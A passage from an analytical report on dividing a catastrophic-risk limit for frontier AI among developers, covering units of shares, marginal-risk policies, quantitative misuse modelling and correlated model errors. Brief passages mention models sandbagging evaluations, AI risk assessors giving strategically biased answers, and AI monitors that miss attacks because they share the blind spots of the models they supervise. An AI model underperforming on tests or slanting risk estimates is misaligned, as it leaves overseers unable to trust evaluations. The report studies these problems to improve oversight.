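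This is a good answer to the problem of listing, but it makes assessment harder. Suppose the authority names eight end states and gives each a share of 10^-4, which leaves 2 × 10^-4 for "other". To check the share for disease, it has to estimate the chance that frontier AI will contribute to mass death from disease by any route. An aircraft engineer can answer the equivalent question by working down from the loss of a function to parts with known failure rates. An AI assessor who works backward from an epidemic has to list the pathways that lead to it. That list is incomplete even though the list of end states is complete, and any missing pathway makes the estimate for disease too low.

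The authority could try to count outcomes directly instead of listing the pathways, since governments and companies already keep some records of epidemics and cyberattacks. It would then have to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Jackson and colleagues report that databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. They also expect attacks made without AI, which are needed for comparison, to become harder to find as people build AI into ordinary work. These records can also help only with the smaller incidents that have already happened.

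The "other" class is the hardest to assess, because it has neither named pathways nor a history. If the authority makes the most cautious assumption, that a catastrophe of this kind is certain, the risk from this class alone exceeds T. If it assumes that the risk is zero, the effect is the same as leaving the class out, and the list is incomplete again. Evidence about the eight named end states does not help the authority choose a figure in between.

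A list of end states is still useful for checking other lists. If an authority has recorded ten pathways to an epidemic and none to a financial collapse, it knows to look for pathways to a collapse next. The authority could also remove the "other" class by setting a limit for only one outcome, such as epidemics caused by engineered pathogens. It would have a better chance of listing the pathways to that outcome, but it would no longer be limiting the total risk from frontier AI.

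## What should a share of AI risk be counted in?

Once an authority has chosen which harms to limit, it has to decide what to assign shares to and what unit to count them in. Aviation regulators assign shares to failure conditions and count them per flight hour, while radiation authorities assign them to sources and count them in millisieverts a year. Frontier AI has no agreed unit. An authority could assign shares to companies, models or hours of use, and its choice could multiply the risk it permits even if T stays the same.

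### What a good unit has to do

A unit suits apportionment if it meets five requirements:

- Shares counted in it add up to the total.
- A holder that uses more units causes more risk, in roughly the same proportion.
- An outsider can check how much a holder has used.
- Each share has one owner, who is able to reduce the risk.
- A holder cannot gain a larger allowance by splitting its activity into more pieces.

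The millisievert does well on all five. If a site releases its gas through two chimneys instead of one, its neighbours get the same dose, so the site gains nothing. Negotiators can also create a common unit for different things, as they did with ozone-depletion potential, which weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys.

The candidate units for frontier AI work less well. In the table, a deployment means one model offered to one group of users in one way, such as through a public chatbot.

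| Unit | Do shares add up? | Does it track harm? | Can an outsider check it? | Is there one owner? | Does it resist splitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if each figure covers everything the developer does | Yes, in principle | With difficulty | Usually, until other firms adapt its models | Mostly, if subsidiaries count as one firm |
| Model | Only if the number of models is fixed | Partly, since harm also depends on access and safeguards | Partly, through tests | Not once other firms adapt it | No |
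| Deployment | Only if the number of deployments is fixed | Better than a model does | Partly, though use inside a company is hidden | Often several | No |
| Capability or pathway | Only if the entries do not overlap | Yes, for the pathways on the list | With difficulty | No, because many firms' models have the same abilities | Only if the list is fixed |
| Training compute | Yes | Poorly | Fairly well | Yes, the firm that trains the model | Yes |
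| Hour of use | Only if total hours are fixed | Poorly, since a few users may cause most of the danger | Only with company records | Often several | No, because the total grows with use |
| Calendar year | Yes, for a given holder | Not by itself | Yes | None, so it needs a holder | Yes |

Training compute is the easiest unit to add and divide. Ten training runs of 10^25 operations use as much as one run of 10^26, so a developer would not use less of its share by splitting a large run into smaller ones. But a model takes the same compute to train whether it has strong safeguards or none, and what a given amount of compute can do changes over time. A compute budget would therefore limit the scale of training much more reliably than it would limit risk.

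OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed basing capability limits on a different measure, perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI published come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Even a perfected version could only mark a level that a model should not pass without safeguards, which is how OpenAI wants to use it. Nobody could divide it into shares, because the sum of two models' perplexities is meaningless.

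The most defensible choice combines two rows of the table and gives each developer a share for each calendar year, covering all its models and all its uses of them.

### How splitting and growth raise the total

Suppose that T is 10^-3 a year, and that the authority expects ten developers to release one model each. It gives each model a share of 10^-4:

10 developers × 1 model × 10^-4 = 10^-3

If each developer releases five models, the same rule permits five times as much:

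10 developers × 5 models × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-3

All fifty files would show compliance. This could happen without any cheating, since developers often sell a model in several sizes and update it during the year. But the rule also gives developers a reason to split their models. A developer whose model has a risk of 3 × 10^-4 could divide it into versions for biology, programming and general use, and claim three shares. The authority would then have to decide whether an update, a compressed copy or a version with new tools counts as a new model.

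A share for each developer removes this incentive, because a firm with five models must keep their combined risk within 10^-4. This need not require much paperwork. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, notes that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. That analysis would have to add up the models' risks. The risk register that Campos and colleagues suggest developers keep would record only the risk level of the riskiest model, so five models at 2 × 10^-5 each would appear as 2 × 10^-5, even if their combined risk were 10^-4.

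Rates per hour of use have a matching flaw. An authority that expects a billion hours of use a year could set a limit of 10^-12 per hour:

10^9 hours × 10^-12 = 10^-3

If use grows to five billion hours, the permitted risk grows to 5 × 10^-3, although every developer is still within its rate. Permitted risk also grows with use in aviation, but each accident there is limited to one aircraft. A developer could also lower its rate without reducing the danger. If its models carry a risk of 2 × 10^-12 per hour, it could give away enough harmless chat to double its hours, which would halve the average to 10^-12. It is also unclear how to count an hour when a thousand copies of a model work in parallel, and theft of a model or an accident during training may involve no hours of customer use.

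Koessler and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators set limits per reactor-year, which avoids the problem of hours but still lets the total risk grow with the number of reactors. For AI, they suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle. However, a limit on harm that occurs within twelve months would miss some slow dangers, because developing a biological weapon may take several years. The authority could instead count all the risk a developer creates during the year, whenever the harm would occur, but the developer would then have to forecast further ahead.

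### Who owns the risk when several firms are involved?

Giving each developer an annual share assumes that each risk belongs to one developer, but several firms can contribute to the same risk. For example, one firm might train a model, a second might adapt it for chemistry, a third might host the adapted model, and a fourth might use it to build an agent that can place orders with suppliers on its own. A customer could then use the agent to make a chemical weapon.

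Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk limit should at least require causation, which lawyers often establish by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's action. If the customer needed the work of all four firms, all four are causes by this test. If the risk is 10^-4 and the authority assigns all of it to each firm, the total comes to 4 × 10^-4. If it assigns a quarter to each, no firm can show that it is within its share without knowing what the other three have done.

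The authority could assign all of the risk to the firm that trained the model. That makes one firm responsible, but it may have little control over the risk, especially if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to copy and alter. The agent's builder has more control over what customers can do, but probably knows the least about the model. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds for frontier companies may be especially justified where no downstream developer could be held accountable instead, which leaves cases like this one open.

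The same test can also assign too little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. If the authority accepted all five arguments, the companies' contributions would add up to zero. Some courts abandon the test in such cases and hold every company liable. That can compensate a victim, but it doesn't show how much of a limited total each company has used.

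### Two proposals for dividing risk inside one company or system

Some proposals avoid disputes between firms by dividing a budget that a single firm or AI system already has.

Campos and colleagues propose dividing a risk budget so that each share covers one capability the developer wants to improve and the harm scenarios linked to it. A company that wants to focus on programming would allot more of the budget to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Experts would advise on the split, considering each capability's benefits, the company's strategy and the model's purpose.

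The developer then turns each part into a pair of thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for its safeguards. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have level 3 security to keep the risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. If the developer cannot reach the required level of safeguards, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues would have experts choose test tasks for their practical meaning. For example, a model that could do a chosen task might raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that such numerical links are still difficult to establish with current methods.

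The strength of this proposal is that one management controls every part and can move risk from one to another. But the parts are hard to keep separate. A model that becomes better at programming may also become better at running laboratory software and at working without supervision, so accepting more cyber risk can also use up the allowance for biological weapons and loss of control. The developer also needs a common scale of severity, because a 1 percent chance of $500 million in damage cannot be added to a 0.1 percent chance of a thousand deaths until someone decides how many dollars of damage to treat as equal to one death.

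Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the risk of a single deployed AI system among its datasets, hardware and models. They define risk as expected harm, which means multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This makes risks easy to add, but it hides the difference between frequent small accidents and a rare disaster. The total budget is the sum of three limits:

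B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

A monitoring program observes only the system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the system's behaviour, compares the prediction with what happens, and identifies which component probably explains any difference. If a component seems to exceed its limit, the program can restrict the data, hardware or models that the system uses.

Nobody can observe the three component risks directly. Banerjee and Raju describe the division as operational, and do not claim that the components act independently or that each one's contribution to the risk can be determined from behaviour alone. Their ratings of the components include the effects of any interactions between them.

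Whether a system meets its limits can depend on that procedure. Suppose each component has a limit of 3 units and the system's total risk is 6, all of it from a capable model that uses a dangerous dataset on powerful hardware. Removing any one of the three would remove all the risk. If the procedure assigns 2 units to each component, the system is within its limits. If it assigns all 6 to the model, the same system exceeds the model's limit. *CENTRY* may still help an operator decide which component to restrict first. But its unit is poorly suited to apportionment, because it has no clear owner when different firms supply the data, the hardware and the model, and because keeping each system within B would not limit the number of systems.

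### The case for measuring only added risk

Many developers ask how much risk their model adds relative to a baseline, rather than estimating the total. This added risk is called marginal risk. Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines: what humans can do, what models could do at an earlier date such as 2023, the developer's previous model, or a competitor's model.

Marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk. A tester can compare novices who use a model with novices who use only a search engine, without knowing how many people want to build a weapon. Measuring it also directs effort to where it makes a difference. If a freely available model already gives the same dangerous help, withholding another may prevent little harm, while the safeguards take the developer time and money. Williams and colleagues consider the general approach of using marginal risk sensible,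 and note that European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

Williams and colleagues are more sceptical when the baseline is a competitor's model. For the risk of misuse to stay the same after a company weakens its safeguards, attackers must already know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They find the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. Accidents such as harmful health advice probably increase with the number of users, whatever a competitor does. A company may also misjudge its competitor's model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitively passed a capability threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models.

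### What company policies allow

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. Microsoft considered what a model adds to the tools already available, including models with published weights, and Amazon made a similar comparison with public research and existing tools. Google DeepMind said it might adjust security levels if a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

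Under Meta's framework, a model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test. Read literally, the test has the same gap as in the asbestos case. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the scenario could occur with either one alone.

Since April 2025, a section on marginal risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.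 By August it was rewriting the document, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

Anthropic has gone further. In its May 2025 policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would be small. The version in force since July 2026 no longer commits Anthropic to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take in any case from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and commits to following those recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It reasons that society cares about the total risk, and that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful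 to set the pace. This is a serious argument about T, but under this policy one developer's limit depends on what the others do, whereas a share is fixed in advance.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose that the risk from the best available model is 10^-4 a year, and that each new release, from whichever company, adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before:

10^-4 × 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 × 10^-4

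After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was, although no company has added more than 10 percent. Williams and colleagues warn that such increases can go unnoticed because each decision seems justified by itself. If the authority had set a limit of 2 × 10^-4, the eighth release would have exceeded it, but comparing that release with the seventh would not have revealed this.

Two changes would make marginal risk more useful for apportionment. Companies could state increases in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. An authority could also keep a running total of the increases. In the example, the first release adds 1 × 10^-5 and the tenth about 2.4 × 10^-5, and the total for all ten is 1.6 × 10^-4.

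The authority could also fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic's current policy suggests a similar approach for novel chemical and biological weapons, comparing a model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example would show an increase of about 160 percent instead of 10 percent. But the comparison gets harder each year, because testers have to reconstruct what people could have done without tools they now use every day.

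## Can catastrophic AI risk be measured well enough to check a share?

If an authority gives each developer a share of 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk estimates it uses to enforce that share need not be exact. But they must distinguish a developer at 5 in 100,000, which is well within its share, from one at 5 in 10,000, which uses half of a total target T of 1 in 1,000.

### What a clean record can prove

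The simplest evidence of safety is that nothing has gone wrong. If each trial has a probability p of ending in an accident, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95 percent upper bound on p, a statistician finds the value at which a clean record would still occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe to support aviation's limit of 10^-9 per flight hour in this way. For a share of 10^-4 a year, the authority would need about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take ten developers 3,000 years.

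If ten developers have each run frontier models for four years without a catastrophe, that is 40 developer-years. The upper bound on each developer's risk is 3/40, or 7.5 percent a year, which is 750 times the share. Even this bound assumes that the risk stayed the same, although the models became much more capable.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody could run enough tests on safety-critical software to establish a failure rate as low as 10^-9 per hour. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to much the same conclusion the same year. They pointed out that if all you know about a program is that it has run for a thousand hours without failing, you can give it only about even odds of running for another thousand.

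### How engineers estimate events they have never seen

Engineers get around this limit by studying how an accident would happen. In a fault tree, they start with the accident and work back through the failures that could cause it. They join failures with AND if all of them must happen, and with OR if any one is enough. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

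At an AND, engineers multiply the probabilities of independent failures, as aircraft manufacturers do. At an OR between independent failures A and B, they use P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance:

10^-3 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-9

By the 3/n rule, engineers can support each figure of 1 in 1,000 with about 3,000 failure-free trials. They therefore need roughly 9,000 trials of the parts instead of 3 billion trials of the whole.

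This works only if engineers know which combinations of failures cause the accident, have measured how often each part fails, and know how the failures are related. An AI model has no parts of this kind. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of assembling it from components they designed. Developers therefore have no blueprint for predicting the model's behaviour and no service records for the mechanism that makes it refuse a dangerous request.

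Misuse is more promising, because many of the steps happen outside the model. A criminal with an excellent AI assistant still has to find a victim, break in, avoid detection and get paid. Analysts can treat those steps as parts of the tree, and they have some data on how often each one succeeds.

### A six-step method for estimating misuse

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed the most detailed method of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

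1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, then select a representative few. For cyberattacks, the categories they suggest produce 560 combinations.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor without useful help from AI, from crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
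4. Choose a test of AI ability to serve as an indicator for each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times, and combine them into a distribution for the total risk.

The fifth step is needed because, as Touzet and colleagues put it, capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output.

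A companion paper applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of the scenarios in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment. Their baseline is:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

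The figure of 0.064 is the chance that an attack succeeds technically. It is the product of the chances of the separate steps, such as 60 percent for getting into the network and 50 percent for running malicious code there. These are best guesses within wide ranges, such as 20 to 90 percent for running the code.

For the AI estimates, the team used two tests. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The simulation then produced these estimates of expected yearly damage:

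| AI available to the attackers | Most likely value | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to complete every task in both tests | $196 million | $30 million | $2.9 billion |

When Murray and colleagues compared averages from simulations with and without AI, risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. The small gap between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline multiplies single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a distribution with a long upper tail.

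It was lower in the other two, where the estimators thought current AI tools were likely to hinder attackers rather than help them. The estimators also sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the results further by removing the very high values that pull up an average.

### Could an authority check a share with these figures?

For the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. If an authority had limited this scenario to $500 million of expected damage a year, the most likely value would be well within the limit, but the 95th percentile would be 3.5 times the limit. To be 95 percent confident of compliance, the authority would have to raise the limit to $1.75 billion, about 17 times the most likely value. If every share included a similar margin, the margins would take up most of T.

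Ransomware is also fairly easy to measure, because attacks are constant and many organisations keep records of them. Even so, Murray and colleagues found estimates of the average ransom payment ranging from about $550,000 to $2.73 million, though for different mixes of companies. Two sources suggested that about 30 percent of victims pay, while in one survey 56 percent had paid and recovered their data.

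Another problem is that the intervals give the uncertainty about average yearly damage from many attacks, whereas an authority applying a catastrophe limit would need to know the chance of a single disaster, such as an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses may contribute much of the expected harm, and that experts find them hard to judge intuitively. They suggest modelling such losses separately, and advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

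The method has other gaps that could make its estimates too low. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues assigned zero probability to routes they had not modelled. They also did not model how an attack's chance of success affects the number of people who try it, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. However, the cyber models also leave out new defences, which could make the estimates too high.

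Adding the missing correlations between factors would require more guesses. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have ten pairwise correlations and ten factors have 45. Many of these are probably large, since a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it. Analysts could ask experts to estimate each correlation, but the uncertainty in those estimates might outweigh the benefit of including them.

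### How reliable is expert judgment?

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two limits. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their figures. The organisers used this procedure to limit individual bias, but it takes weeks or months for a single scenario.

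To cover all nine scenarios, the team therefore simulated experts by instructing an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. The figures in the table above come from those answers. The team could compare simulated and human experts for ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high.

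Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were closer, the upper figures in the table could be far too low. The humans made mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

There is some evidence that experts can catch errors. Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging for baseline estimates, which a specialist can check against experience of real attacks, but no one has comparable experience of criminals using AI models that do not exist yet.

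One of the ransomware models makes a testable prediction. It implies that once AI can complete every BountyBench task, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If they saw no such increase, that would count against the model, but AI and crime are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to show what caused a trend.

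Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be tested this way. Jackson and colleagues note that the AI catastrophes in question have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can check that a model is consistent with itself, for example by seeing whether its conclusions hold when they vary the inputs. They can also ask a second team to estimate the same risk. Agreement would be reassuring, but both teams could be wrong for the same reason.

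Poor testing is one likely shared reason. If testers fail to bring out what an AI model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), every estimate based on the tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts included this possibility explicitly, it would dominate all other sources of uncertainty.

### What did an experiment with novices show?

An experiment can replace an expert's guess about one of the steps. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a biology laboratory, modelled on the work needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet.

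In the group with AI, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the whole sequence of core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the group without it. With so few successes, a standard calculation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's, so the result is compatible with AI being either a serious hindrance or a substantial help.

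Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success by a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even if an analyst knew every other factor in a biological risk model exactly, this interval would leave the risk uncertain by a factor of 3.5.

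A larger trial would help, but it would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5 to 7 percent. That is nearly thirty times as many participants in total as the 2026 trial had. The result would apply to the AI models tested, which developers would probably have replaced before the researchers could publish. The 2026 trial already has this problem, since its models are more than a year old.

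Even a precise result would not be an estimate of catastrophic risk, because it would not show how much real attackers differ from study volunteers or whether they could release a pathogen that spreads. Trials like this one are valuable because they can show that experts have badly misjudged a step, but a developer could not use one alone to show that its risk is within a share of 10^-4.

### Who gains from a low estimate?

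When an estimate is this uncertain, a developer that needs a low figure to launch a product can produce one without saying anything false. It can leave out a scenario that would raise the figure, stop testing a model early, choose experts who give lower estimates, or report the most likely value instead of the average. In the ransomware study, switching between human and simulated experts could by itself change the estimated increase in risk more than tenfold.

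These errors would not cancel out across the industry, because every developer has the same incentive. If ten developers each report a risk of 10^-4 and each figure is a third of the true one, the true total is 3 × 10^-3, three times T. Simulated experts could add another bias. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI models would help assess the danger from systems like themselves, and that more capable models might give strategically biased answers.

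It would take a long time to learn from experience that a developer had understated its risk. Suppose a developer reports a catastrophe risk of 10^-4 a year when the true risk is 10^-3. It has about a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and its clean record will seem to support the lower figure. Penalties after a catastrophe are a weak deterrent when one is so unlikely to happen while the current managers are in charge.

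Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement that would help, in which regulators require developers to build risk models, independent experts audit them, and the regulators compare the results with a tolerance they have already set. An auditor could spot a missing scenario or a half-hearted test. But if the evidence supports any figure from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, even an honest auditor has little basis for rejecting a developer's choice of $200 million.

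### Are rough estimates still worth making?

Nuclear power was also new when engineers first discussed limits on the probability of accidents. F. R. Farmer, a British safety specialist, proposed such a limit in 1967, eight years before the Reactor Safety Study. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty but endorsed the basic method. If engineers had waited for reliable estimates before proposing limits, they would have had less reason to collect the data that later improved the estimates.

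This is a good reason to start estimating AI risk now, but a weaker reason to expect the estimates to improve as they did for reactors. Reactor operators could count the failures of similar pumps and valves at many plants over decades.

Published numbers are also easier to criticise than words. Almost any outcome would be consistent with a developer's claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. But if the developer predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, Murray and colleagues argue, analysts know to revisit the model. Experts who disagree about a total can trace the disagreement to a particular step and look for evidence about it.

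Rankings may be more reliable than the numbers behind them. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most. A regulator deciding where to spend money or which developer to inspect first may need only a ranking.

A share, however, is an absolute limit. Suppose one risk model puts three developers' risks at 1, 2 and 4 in 100,000, and another puts them at 10, 20 and 40 in 100,000. The two models rank the developers identically. With a share of 10 in 100,000, all three pass under the first model, but two fail under the second. To enforce the share, the authority would have to know which model was right. Aviation authorities avoid this problem for software errors by setting requirements for how rigorously manufacturers develop and check the software, without asking for a failure rate.

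## Do the risks from different AI developers add up?

Even if an authority had an accurate risk figure for every developer, it would still need to know whether the sum of those figures is a safe upper limit on the total. A common worry is that AI developers will not fail independently, because they train similar models on similar data and hire the same contractors. Such dependence can mean either correlation or interaction, and only interaction can make the total larger than the separate assessments imply.

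Risks are correlated if catastrophes at different developers tend to happen in the same years, for example because every developer relies on software with the same flaw. Risks interact if one developer's activity changes the chance of a catastrophe at another, for example by pressuring it to release a model before it has finished testing. Correlation affects how often catastrophes coincide, but not the chance of one at any given developer.

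### Why correlation cannot push the total over the limit

For any two events A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is never negative, so the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the two chances. To extend this to any number of developers, let N be the number of developers that cause a catastrophe in a given year. In a year with at least one catastrophe, N is 1 or more, and in any other year it is 0. The chance of at least one catastrophe therefore cannot exceed the average value of N. That average is the sum of the developers' separate chances:

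P(at least one) ≤ p1 + p2 + … + pn

Mathematicians call this the union bound. The proof never assumes independence, because averages add up whether or not the events are related.

If five developers each have a risk of 10^-3 a year, the bound is 5 × 10^-3. How close the real figure comes to it depends on how the failures are related:

| Relation between failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
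|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0.005 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.00499 | about 0.00001 |
| They always coincide | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the five always fail together, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only a fifth of the bound, but the chance of two or more is about a hundred times what it would be if they failed independently. An authority that limits the chance of at least one catastrophe can therefore add up shares without knowing how correlated the failures are, and the usual requirement that sources be roughly independent is stricter than necessary.

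The bound holds only if each developer's figure includes the risk from common causes. Suppose all five rely on the same outside contractor, whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe at each of them. If every developer leaves out this risk because it considers the contractor responsible, all five figures and their sum are too low.

### When the shares fail

Interaction breaks the scheme if assessors examine each developer as though it were alone. Suppose that T is 5 × 10^-3 and that each of the five developers, assessed by itself, is exactly at its share of 10^-3. In reality, each adds 0.5 × 10^-3 to the risk of every other. Each developer has four rivals, so its true risk is:

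10^-3 + 4 × 0.5 × 10^-3 = 3 × 10^-3

The sum for all five is 1.5 × 10^-2, three times T, although every file shows compliance. The union bound still holds for the true figures, but the authority added up the figures in the files instead.

No developer could solve this by itself. If one removed all the risk it would have had alone, its rivals would still keep its risk at 2 × 10^-3, twice its share. The total risk also grows faster than the number of developers. If there were ten such developers, each would have nine rivals and the total would be 5.5 × 10^-2, so doubling the number of developers would multiply the risk by about 3.7.

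Correlation does matter if simultaneous failures do more harm than the same failures spread over several years. After one attack on a power grid, engineers can borrow crews and spare parts from neighbouring regions, but they couldn't if attackers hit every region at once. Suppose that one attack would kill 1,000 people and five at once would kill 20,000. With the risks in the table, independent attacks would cause about 5 expected deaths a year, while attacks that always coincide would cause 20. An authority could add a second limit on the chance of a very large combined disaster, but it could not determine from the developers' separate files whether their combined risk was within that limit.

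Some harms also result from the combined effects of several developers' systems, and no developer's figure includes them. If four developers' agents damaged the same payment network during one incident, and each developer's agents did $300 million of damage, the total would be $1.2 billion, above the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Each developer might correctly conclude that its own agents would not do $1 billion of damage. The union bound covers only catastrophes that at least one developer has counted.

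### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, while chance alone would give a third. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

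Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

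Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option may be more tempting than the others or the official answer may be wrong. The measure also covers only which mistakes two models make when both are wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong at once.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. If the three models' errors are similar in size, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by only about 15 percent, compared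 with 67 percent if the errors were uncorrelated.

Exam answers and forecasts are a long way from catastrophes, and neither result shows how often several developers' models would fail dangerously in the same year. The results are more directly relevant to developers that use one AI model to supervise another. Suppose that a model attempts something dangerous in 1 in 100 tasks and that a monitoring model misses 1 in 100 of those attempts:

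10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-4

If the two models have the same blind spots and the monitor misses half of the attempts, the rate is 5 × 10^-3, fifty times as high. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They overstated accuracy especially for some models from their own company. A developer might therefore do better to buy its monitor from a competitor, but the two models could still share many errors.

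This kind of correlation makes a developer's own figure wrong, because the developer has multiplied probabilities that are not independent. Aircraft manufacturers use common mode analysis to avoid the same error. Once each developer's figure is right, correlation between different developers' failures cannot make the sum too low.

### One testing company and four developers

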